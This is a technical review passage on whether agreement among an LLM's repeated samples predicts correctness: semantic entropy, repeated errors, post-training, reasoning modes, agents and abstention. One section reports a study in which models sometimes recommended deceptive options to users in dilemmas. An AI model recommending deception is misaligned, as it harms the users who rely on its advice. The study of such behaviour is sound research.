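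Some of a real model's right answers also vary between samples, which makes the later model's disagreements even less useful. If a tenth of each model's right answers vary, the earlier model's samples disagree on 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so 60% of the warnings are justified. The later model's samples disagree on 10 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so fewer than 10% of its warnings are justified.

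*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* gives a real example, using GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered finance questions in their original form and in three altered versions, for example with the options reordered, the wording changed or irrelevant text added. The researchers gave each set of answers a consistency score from 0 to 1. The counts below are scaled to 1,000 observations.

| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
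|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 845 | 52 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 68 | 35 | 34% |

The odds of error were about eight times as high when consistency was low. But 60% of the errors were in the consistent group, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to perfect consistency only reduced the share of all observations that were consistent and wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%.

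Four answers are a small sample, so some of these errors might have varied if the researchers had tried more versions. The test also differed from plain resampling because each altered version gave the model a new prompt.

### Errors that survive a change of prompt

A model can repeat an answer to one version of a prompt and drop it when the prompt changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, used such changes to sort the errors that 16 open models made on multiple-choice questions. The models were released between 2021 and 2024 and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they put the six worked examples that precede each question in 50 different orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders.

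Their measure of consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer. If 18 of 20 versions lead to one option and 2 to another, consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A split of 17 and 3 gives 0.745. The researchers set the threshold at 0.8, so in this example a model can change its answer for two of the 20 versions and still count as consistent.

Accuracy barely reflected how often the answers changed. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across orderings. Yet it changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. Its accuracy stayed stable because the questions it gained with one ordering roughly balanced the ones it lost.

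On TruthfulQA, most errors persisted through every or nearly every change. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model kept answering that the mouse will ask for a glass of milk, which is the plot of a well-known picture book. On Med-HALT, a much larger share of errors depended on the prompt. The same model's answers often varied between numbers, such as 1, 1.5 and 2 hours for the point at which a stalled labour counts as arrested.

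These examples fit the idea that learned mistakes repeat and guesses vary. They don't establish it, because Ganesh and colleagues inferred the likely origin of each mistake from web searches, without access to the training text. The comparison between the collections is also flawed because the researchers altered the prompts in different ways. Reordering the options changes which letter stands for which answer, and models tend to choose some letters more often than others. Reordering the worked examples leaves the question and its options unchanged. Some of the extra variation on Med-HALT may therefore come from reordering the options.

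A model can stop repeating an error consistently when it is given outside text. On a third collection, Wiki-FACTOR, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly chose a passage saying that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. Ganesh and colleagues then added a search step that put a Wikipedia document in the prompt. Some paraphrases retrieved a document with the right year, 1989, and the model corrected its answer, but others didn't, and it still chose 1992. The answers improved, but their consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

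### Do detectors track consistency or correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four common detection scores follow consistency more closely than correctness. None of them uses repeated samples. The first is the model's perplexity, which measures how improbable the chosen answer is under the model. The second is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. The third compares the model's internal representations of the question and the answer. The fourth, adapted from SelfCheckGPT, prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

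For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores separately over right and wrong answers. They then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the 16 differences between these averages centre on zero. They repeated the test for consistent and inconsistent answers. A small p-value means that differences like these would be unlikely if the true centre were zero.

| Collection | Tests with p below 0.05, right against wrong | Tests with p below 0.05, consistent against inconsistent |
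|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The researchers conclude from these results that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness, but the table supports a weaker claim. Half of the tests on correctness were also significant, and the results for consistency and correctness differ sharply only on TruthfulQA, where so many errors are consistent that consistency is a poor indicator of correctness.

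The p-values also don't measure how well a detector works on individual questions. If a detector's average were only slightly higher for wrong answers in all 16 models, the p-value would be tiny, but the detector would be nearly useless. The researchers point out that averaging can also hide useful information. The 16 models come from only six families, so they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. An AUROC for each property would have been a more direct comparison. The conclusion is still plausible, because *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that AUROCs fall for every kind of detector when the errors repeat.

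### Agreement on very hard questions

GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got about 91% of the finance observations right. Two studies looked at models that answer far fewer questions correctly, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The samples were drawn by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, 50 for each question, using questions from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement and the correctness of the majority answer had a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On GPQA, at least 80% of the samples from the full-size GPT-4.1 agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

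The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the test on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. Average agreement was again higher among the full model's samples (89%) than among those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (82%), but both models got 48% of the questions right.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models. The table groups the GPQA questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

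| Share giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B, majority right | Llama-3-8B, majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 34% of 56 questions | 30% of 79 questions |
| 50 to 75% | 28% of 83 questions | 33% of 84 questions |
| 75 to 100% | 53% of 59 questions | 29% of 35 questions |

High agreement was informative for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's single-sample accuracy was 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random choice, so there was little knowledge for agreement to reflect.

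Voting also lowers accuracy when a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model picks the right option in 30% of its samples and a particular wrong option in 45%, a vote over many samples will nearly always choose the wrong option. Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. The percentages of questions harmed include even tiny losses, such as those on questions the model almost never gets right, where voting can lower accuracy by only a point or two.

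High agreement is an especially poor reason to prefer one model over another. Ding ran a smaller test on three of Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, reaching 80% on 88% of the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more of them correctly (63% against 58%). *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine, where models that gave more consistent answers were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes. Within any one model, though, consistency on a concept didn't predict whether the model was vulnerable to mistakes on that concept.

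Some answers counted as errors in these studies may not be errors. On one GPQA question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D, while the answer key gives B. Ding notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. When a model's repeated answer differs from the key, the key is usually right, but not always.

### Repeating a letter

On multiple-choice tests, a model may repeat an error because it prefers a position in the list. Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and had GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answer each version 50 times. Judged by content rather than letter, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D too rarely, about 15 or 16% of the time, regardless of which option was listed there.

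So a model can answer "C" fifty times because it prefers that position, without being committed to the option's content. Resampling the same prompt won't reveal this because the order never changes, but reordering the options will, and it takes no more compute than drawing another sample. This doesn't apply to an open question such as Tarrow's birth year, which has no listed options.

### What post-training does

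A language model first learns to continue text, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, its developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, using examples of good replies and preferences between replies. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training.

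The researchers counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each model made between 38 and 104 confident errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards, 10 to 35 times as many. Qwen3-8B went from 50 to 1,768. The researchers then drew ten new samples at temperature 0.7 for each confident error of the post-trained models. In 68.4% of cases, all ten samples gave the same false answer as before. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 afterwards.

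Part of the increase came from the prompt format. Post-trained models normally receive a question inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. When the researchers removed the template, three of the models still made 4.1, 6.0 and 13.7 times as many confident errors as before post-training. The rest of the increase must come from changes to the models themselves.

If a model that answers 1871 ten times had learned the year from a misprinted dictionary during pretraining, it should have been fairly sure of 1871 before post-training as well. If it became sure only afterwards, 1871 looks more like a guess that post-training has made more probable, unless the post-training examples taught the wrong year. The confident errors were also most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, and a widely shared misconception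 about such a subject is unlikely.

Huang and colleagues resampled only the confident errors, which still made up just 5 to 16% of each post-trained model's errors. The 68.4% is therefore not the share of all errors that repeat.

Ganesh and colleagues tested three Llama models with and without post-training on three question collections. In seven of the nine comparisons, the post-trained version changed its answer on more of the questions when the prompt changed. Both exceptions involved Llama 3 8B. With post-training, the share of questions on which its answer changed fell from 48% to 31% on Med-HALT and by about one percentage point on TruthfulQA. Post-training may make a model repeat itself more when the prompt stays the same without making it steadier when the prompt changes.

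### What reasoning does

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't show what the reasoning does, because the two usually differ in training data, size and much else. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on and off without changing the model's parameters. Althoubi tested the 8B and 32B versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

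His collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random from the samples, are the same. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose that two of eight samples give Tarrow's correct birth year, four give 1871 and two give 1874. The six wrong answers give C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or 0.47. C would be 1 if all six were 1871 and 0 if all six differed. Unlike entropy, C leaves out the correct answers and measures only how the wrong ones are spread. It is undefined for a problem with fewer than two wrong answers.

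The table shows the average index with reasoning off and then on. The last two columns show how often the model got a problem mostly wrong, with at most three of eight samples correct.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
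| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, since they involve only two models. Four of the ten differences also have confidence intervals that include zero, so the evidence comes from all ten differences going in the same direction.

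A model that reasons gets the easier problems right, so its remaining errors come from harder problems, which might lead to more repeated errors regardless of reasoning. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. A preference for certain answer letters can't easily explain the rise either, because the index also rose on the mathematics problems, which have no answer options.

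He also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers, for instance from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence than the index, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer different answers even if its errors are as scattered as before.

Reasoning thus made the errors more alike but much rarer. The share of problems that the models usually got wrong fell in every comparison, on average from 36.9% to 13.6%. These two effects roughly cancel out when the answer is chosen by a vote over samples. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples produced about a quarter fewer errors than using a single sample, both for four reasoning models and for four without reasoning.

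With reasoning on, agreement still predicted correctness well, though slightly less well than before. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. These values are all far above the 0.51 that Huang and colleagues report after post-training, even though both studies include the post-trained Qwen3-8B. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. A model can go wrong in many ways on a mathematics problem, but a question about an obscure person may bring up only one plausible name.

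Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 600 tokens before giving its letter, and that by then the letter was almost certain, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. The letter's odds over the next option were typically hundreds of millions to one. Samples of the same question therefore seem to differ because the model wrote different reasoning, and that reasoning largely determines the answer. Errors repeat when different lines of reasoning lead to the same wrong answer. Text written before the answer could also explain the mismatch between token probabilities and scatter in Mudgal's small models, if those models wrote any.

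Bahuguna could not explain why agreement is such a poor guide on GPQA. Althoubi proposes his result as the explanation, but it can't be the full one, because neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode like the one Althoubi switched on and off. Bahuguna's models did write out some steps, but so did Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, when it used about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 5,300 with the mode on. Models already tend to repeat wrong answers without a reasoning mode, and reasoning increases that tendency.

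### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long reply, an error can also repeat because the model continues from its own earlier text. Suppose a model writing Tarrow's biography invents an apprenticeship in Leeds. If it then names the workshop where he trained, it will probably name one in Leeds. Most other samples that continue from the same sentence will probably also place the workshop in Leeds, because they all follow the same invented detail.

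Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often false claims follow one another in long factual replies from Qwen3 models. He divided the chance that a claim is unsupported after an unsupported claim by the chance that it is unsupported after a supported one. He used only replies that contained both kinds of claim, to keep difficult topics from distorting the comparison. The ratio rose from 1.08 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 for the model with 8 billion.

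The ratio makes the 8B model look worse than it is. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The 8B model's rate was 29%. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one, which is about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the 8B model. The 8B model is therefore less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another, but an unsupported claim raises its risk by about 21 percentage points, compared with only 6 for the smallest model.

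Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for the unsupported claims and found it 28 to 34% lower for those that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. In the 8B model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. Across the four models, the follow-on claims outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858, although the imbalance was much smaller in the 8B model, at 1,448 to 650. Someone who checks a long reply this way will get a stronger warning about the first unsupported claim in a run than about the ones that follow.

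## Disagreement that does not come from guessing

Disagreement among samples indicates guessing only if a model that knows the answer gives it on nearly every sample, and often it doesn't. Suppose Tarrow built 30 organs and someone asks a model to name one. Ten samples could name organs in ten different churches and all be right. The entropy would be 2.30 nats, the same as for ten different invented birth years.

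### Several correct answers

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures this effect with 539 sets of three matched questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because it leaves out something essential, so the right response is to ask what the user means. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy. In the last column, any committed answer to an ambiguous question counts as an error.

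| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

If a model can give N equally good answers to a question and is equally likely to give each, the entropy of its answers is ln N. For three answers that is 1.10 nats, slightly more than the 1.03 nats for ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 among three birth years, only one of which can be right.

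Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 were the most accurate of the five models, and their scores fell the most when questions had multiple valid answers. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one valid answer and repeat it, while a large one knows several and varies among them. If so, the large model would look less certain because it knows more answers.

The problem also appears with newer models and with methods other than repeated sampling. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6, the number of meaning clusters scored 0.34 on questions with one answer and −0.03 on questions with several, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. Asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one answer but only 0.625 on questions with several.

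Some questions have far more good answers than anyone would sample. McCabe and colleagues compiled a small set of questions with up to 722 acceptable answers each.

### Ambiguous questions

Suppose Tarrow's father was also called Edmund and was born in 1841. A model that has learned both dates might answer 1841 in half its samples and 1868 in the other half. The entropy of its answers would be 0.69 nats, even though it guessed neither date.

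In practice, models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question. One such question in *Why Don't You Know?* asks who first won "all three of those tournaments" in European football, without naming them. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and the other four models did so on less than 1%. They instead answered with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The earlier *MAQA* (2024) also found that ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC much less than questions with several answers. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

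Sampled answers can disagree because a question is ambiguous, not because the model lacks knowledge. But if every sample makes the same assumption about what the question means, resampling the same prompt won't reveal the ambiguity. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate several clarifications or rewordings of a question and measure how much the answers change between them. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) divides the uncertainty among the words of the question, which shows the user what to clarify.

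### Different levels of detail

"August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) uses this example to argue that graders should accept correct answers at several levels of detail. Clustering by two-way entailment puts the two answers in separate clusters, as it did with the BSkyB dates.

Suppose that four of ten replies say Tarrow was born on 12 March 1868, three say March 1868 and three say 1868. A program that matches answers strictly would sort them into three clusters, with an entropy of 1.09 nats, although no two replies conflict.

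One remedy is to compare answers at the level of detail they share. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) arranges dates and places in hierarchies, such as city, region, country and continent, and finds the finest level at which a model's answer agrees with the reference. The same procedure could compare samples with each other. All ten replies about Tarrow agree on the year. If some gave 12 March 1868 and others 3 June 1868, they would still agree on the year but conflict on the day. That would suggest that only the day is a guess, which a single entropy for the whole answer can't show.

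### Mistakes in clustering

A clustering program can split one meaning into two clusters, which raises the entropy, or merge two meanings into one cluster, which lowers it. If five replies give 1868 and five give 1871, a wrong merge reduces the entropy from 0.69 nats to zero.

Clustering sometimes splits answers that mean the same thing or merges answers that differ in meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models clustered short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors were splits between wordy refusals that meant the same thing, so a model that repeatedly refuses can seem less consistent than it is. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 answer pairs that an entailment model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The audit did not measure wrong splits because it covered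 only merged pairs.

The order of the samples can also affect the entropy. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure treats equivalence as all or nothing, though real judgments often aren't. Suppose the judge accepts "around 1868" as equivalent to both "in 1868" and "in the late 1860s", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. Of ten replies, four are "in 1868", two are "around 1868" and four are "in the late 1860s". The program compares each reply with the first member of each cluster. If "around 1868" comes first, all ten replies form one cluster and the entropy is zero. If either of the others comes first, the clusters have six and four members and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Li and Du avoid this by letting a reply belong partly to several clusters.

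A better judge would reduce these errors, but some cases have no single correct clustering. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, makes this point about its own method. It instructs the judge to group answers that recommend the same drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs in the same class, so the instructions support either grouping or separating them. The better choice depends on whether the user cares about the drug or the class.

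### Uncertainty in the model and in the question

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, and more or better training could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that would remain even with perfect knowledge, because the question allows more than one answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both by comparing the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*:

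CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part is KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −ln of the probability the model assigns to that answer. Suppose a model splits its probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three birth years. Whichever year is right, its probability is at most 0.5, so the epistemic part is at least 0.69 nats. Scattered answers to trivia questions are therefore a sign of ignorance.

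The argument fails when several answers are correct. A model asked for one component of the fire triangle could say heat, fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true shares as 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, based on how often Wikipedia mentions each one in this context. A model whose answers matched those shares would have an entropy of about 1.1 nats but no epistemic uncertainty.

They also prove that no formula based on the model's distribution alone can separate the two kinds. Any distribution a model gives over K answers could match the true distribution, in which case the epistemic part is zero. But the model's least probable answer has a probability of at most 1/K, and if that answer is the only correct one, the epistemic part is at least ln K. The model's samples would look the same in both cases.

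The researchers took pairs of questions and measured how often semantic entropy was higher for the question with more epistemic uncertainty. Across six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, this was true of 73 to 91% of pairs on TriviaQA. On a version of MAQA, whose questions have several correct answers, the range was 52 to 59%, barely better than chance.

That collapse depends partly on a demanding definition of knowledge. A model that answers "fuel" every time is never wrong, but under this definition it counts as highly uncertain because it gives heat and oxygen almost no probability. *Why Don't You Know?* also took its questions from MAQA but accepted any valid answer, and semantic entropy predicted errors about as well as before for Llama 3.1 8B. With Tomov and colleagues' definition, the same model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.54. So semantic entropy is a poor guide to whether a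 model knows the full range of answers, but for some models it can still help predict whether the next answer will be right.

### Feeding an answer back to the model

Samples from one prompt can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so some methods change the prompt. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, insert a possible answer into the prompt and check whether the model copies it. If the model has learned that a question has only one answer but not which one, it should repeat the inserted answer. If many answers would fit, its answers should continue to vary.

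Their worked example is the unfinished sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in", and it proceeds in three steps:

1. The model gives Sweden a probability of 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2. The entropy is 1.05 nats.
2. The program puts a completed sentence in front of the unfinished one. After "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", the probability of Sweden rises to 0.9. After the version with Norway, Norway rises to 0.9. After the version with Europe, the three stay close together, at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.
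3. The entropies are now 0.39, 0.39 and 1.09 nats. The method keeps the lowest, 0.39, and treats a low value as a sign of missing knowledge.

With the prompt "Sweden has beautiful", by contrast, the entropy should stay high even after the model reads "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", because "lakes" and "cities" are still reasonable ways to complete the prompt.

To test the method, the researchers needed to know which uncertainty came from missing knowledge, so they used a larger model as a reference. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. On Wikipedia text, the method reached an AUROC of about 0.70 with LLaMA models, compared with 0.55 for plain entropy. It failed with Pythia, another family of open models, which seemed to repeat whatever was in the prompt.

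In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, a related method for questions with several answers. It measures how well the model's answers withstand misleading information in the prompt. Tomov and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where its score fell from 0.81 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on the MAQA questions. Semantic entropy also scored 0.54 on MAQA, so the extra prompts gave no advantage there. Tomov and colleagues argue that the method makes unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to context. A model that adopts any claim it reads will seem ignorant of facts it knows, much as Pythia did. However, their test used the demanding definition of knowledge, so iterative prompting might still help predict wrong answers.

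### Agents that take different routes

Repeated runs of an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, can differ in their actions as well as their answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents separate tools to search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, and Mehta counted the different sequences of actions for each question.

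| Model | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | Correlation between sequences and accuracy, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |

Varied behaviour was correlated with failure in all four models, but much of the correlation comes from question difficulty. Hard questions lead to more searching and more errors, so the correlation can appear even if the variation itself isn't evidence about the answer. Mehta measured difficulty as the average accuracy of all four models on a question. After adjusting for it, the correlation was substantial only for Gemini and disappeared for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a lack of variation, since Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the questions.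 The adjustment may also be too strong, because each model's own accuracy is part of the difficulty measure.

Different routes can lead to the same answer, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to vary its route. The number of steps correlated with the number of routes, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.74. Llama took four or more routes on 104 of the 200 questions and still got nearly two-thirds of those right.

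The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong. On the hardest questions, there were 61 cases in which a model took only one or two routes, and the grader marked 52 of them wrong. An annotator judged that about 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the reference answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". That leaves about 36 real errors, or 59% of the 61 cases instead of 85%. The 30% is a rough figure because only one person made these judgments. With the original grading, three of the four models did worse on hard questions when they were consistent, but with a more flexible matching rule, all four did better, by 9 to 16 percentage points.

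### Choices that change between samples

A model's repeated answers can disagree even when it isn't missing any facts. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which they had to recommend either an honest option or a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so a change in its recommendation doesn't indicate a missing fact.

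For each dilemma, the researchers sampled five lines of reasoning at temperature 1 and compared the first recommendation with the other four. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the model's internal representations, so a small disturbance is enough to move the model out of them.

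The resampling result alone is weak evidence for that explanation. In two samples of the same dilemma, "deceptive, then honest" is as likely as "honest, then deceptive". If 80% of all recommendations are honest, a deceptive one must therefore flip four times as often as an honest one. Any minority choice would look fragile in this test. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers checked which option the model favoured after each sentence of its reasoning, and the stretches in which it favoured deception were shorter than the honest ones, even when it finally chose deception.

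A single reply shows little sign of this instability. Gemma 3 27B gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9 whether that recommendation was honest or deceptive. When Gemini 3 Flash read the reasoning with the decision removed, it correctly predicted about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance.

These models recommended deception to a user but did not lie about a fact themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model that knew Tarrow's birth year and lied about it would give a different year each time.

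### What better questions and clustering can remove

A more specific question can prevent some disagreement that does not come from guessing. For example, "In what year was Edmund Tarrow, the organ builder, born?" specifies both the level of detail and which Tarrow is meant. With agents, comparing only the final answers avoids counting different steps as disagreement. When the question can't be reworded, a detector can take its ambiguity into account. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, although the method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear.

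Narrowing a question with several correct answers can change what knowledge it tests. "Which organ did Tarrow finish in 1901?" has one answer, but a model that can name several of his organs may not know it. Sometimes a narrower question would no longer ask what the user wants to know. Tomov and colleagues give the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, to which metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. Perfect clustering would correctly find three clusters because the answers are different.

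Neither remedy helps when the choice itself is unstable. Yuan and colleagues used dilemmas with two fixed options, labelled A and B, so there was nothing to cluster and the level of detail could not vary. The recommendations still changed between samples.

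## Why stalling and inventing can scatter alike

A model that doesn't know Tarrow's birth year can invent one or stall instead of answering. Disagreement scores count every sample as an attempt to answer, so a set of stalls can get the same score as a set of inventions.

The assumption was nearly true of the models researchers used to develop these scores. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3 seldom said it couldn't answer, even when its answer was wrong. In *LUQ* (2024), a study of uncertainty in long replies, GPT-4 declined some questions, while the other models generally tried to answer them all. Models released in 2025 decline far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the factual questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini declined 49.7%, and gpt-oss-20b declined 55.9%.

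A small change to the prompt can decide whether a model stalls or invents. Joo and colleagues asked GPT-3 how many senior games a coach had played. It answered 250, but the reference answer was 400. They then supplied the opening words of the answer, "Undoubtedly it is", which added no information about the coach, and GPT-3 continued by saying that the question was impossible to answer.

### The same number for different replies

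Semantic entropy depends only on how many replies fall into each meaning cluster, so very different sets of replies can score the same.

| The ten replies about Tarrow | Clusters | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different invented years | ten of 1 | 2.30 |
| Ten stalls, each for a different reason | ten of 1 | 2.30 |
| "I have no reliable date for him", ten times | one of 10 | 0 |
| 1871, ten times | one of 10 | 0 |
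| 1868, ten times | one of 10 | 0 |

Invented years vary because the model is guessing, but stalls can vary because there are several valid ways to reply without giving a year. If a model has no information about Tarrow, its replies could include a truthful statement that it has no date for him, a question about which Tarrow the user means, and a suggestion to look in the parish register. These replies differ in meaning but don't conflict, just as the names of ten organs that Tarrow built would differ without conflicting.

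Whether ten stalls count as ten meanings also depends on the entailment program, which works better on statements than on stalls. A question like "Which Edmund Tarrow do you mean?" is neither true nor false, so it can't entail anything. "I don't know" and "I have no reliable date for him" are similar in meaning but not identical, so one program might group them together and another might not.

Training can make stalls more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses entropy to teach a model when to withhold an answer. If such training gives the model a single stock sentence for declining, its entropy on the questions it declines will drop from high to zero, although the training has given it no new information about them.

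### Six stalls and four inventions

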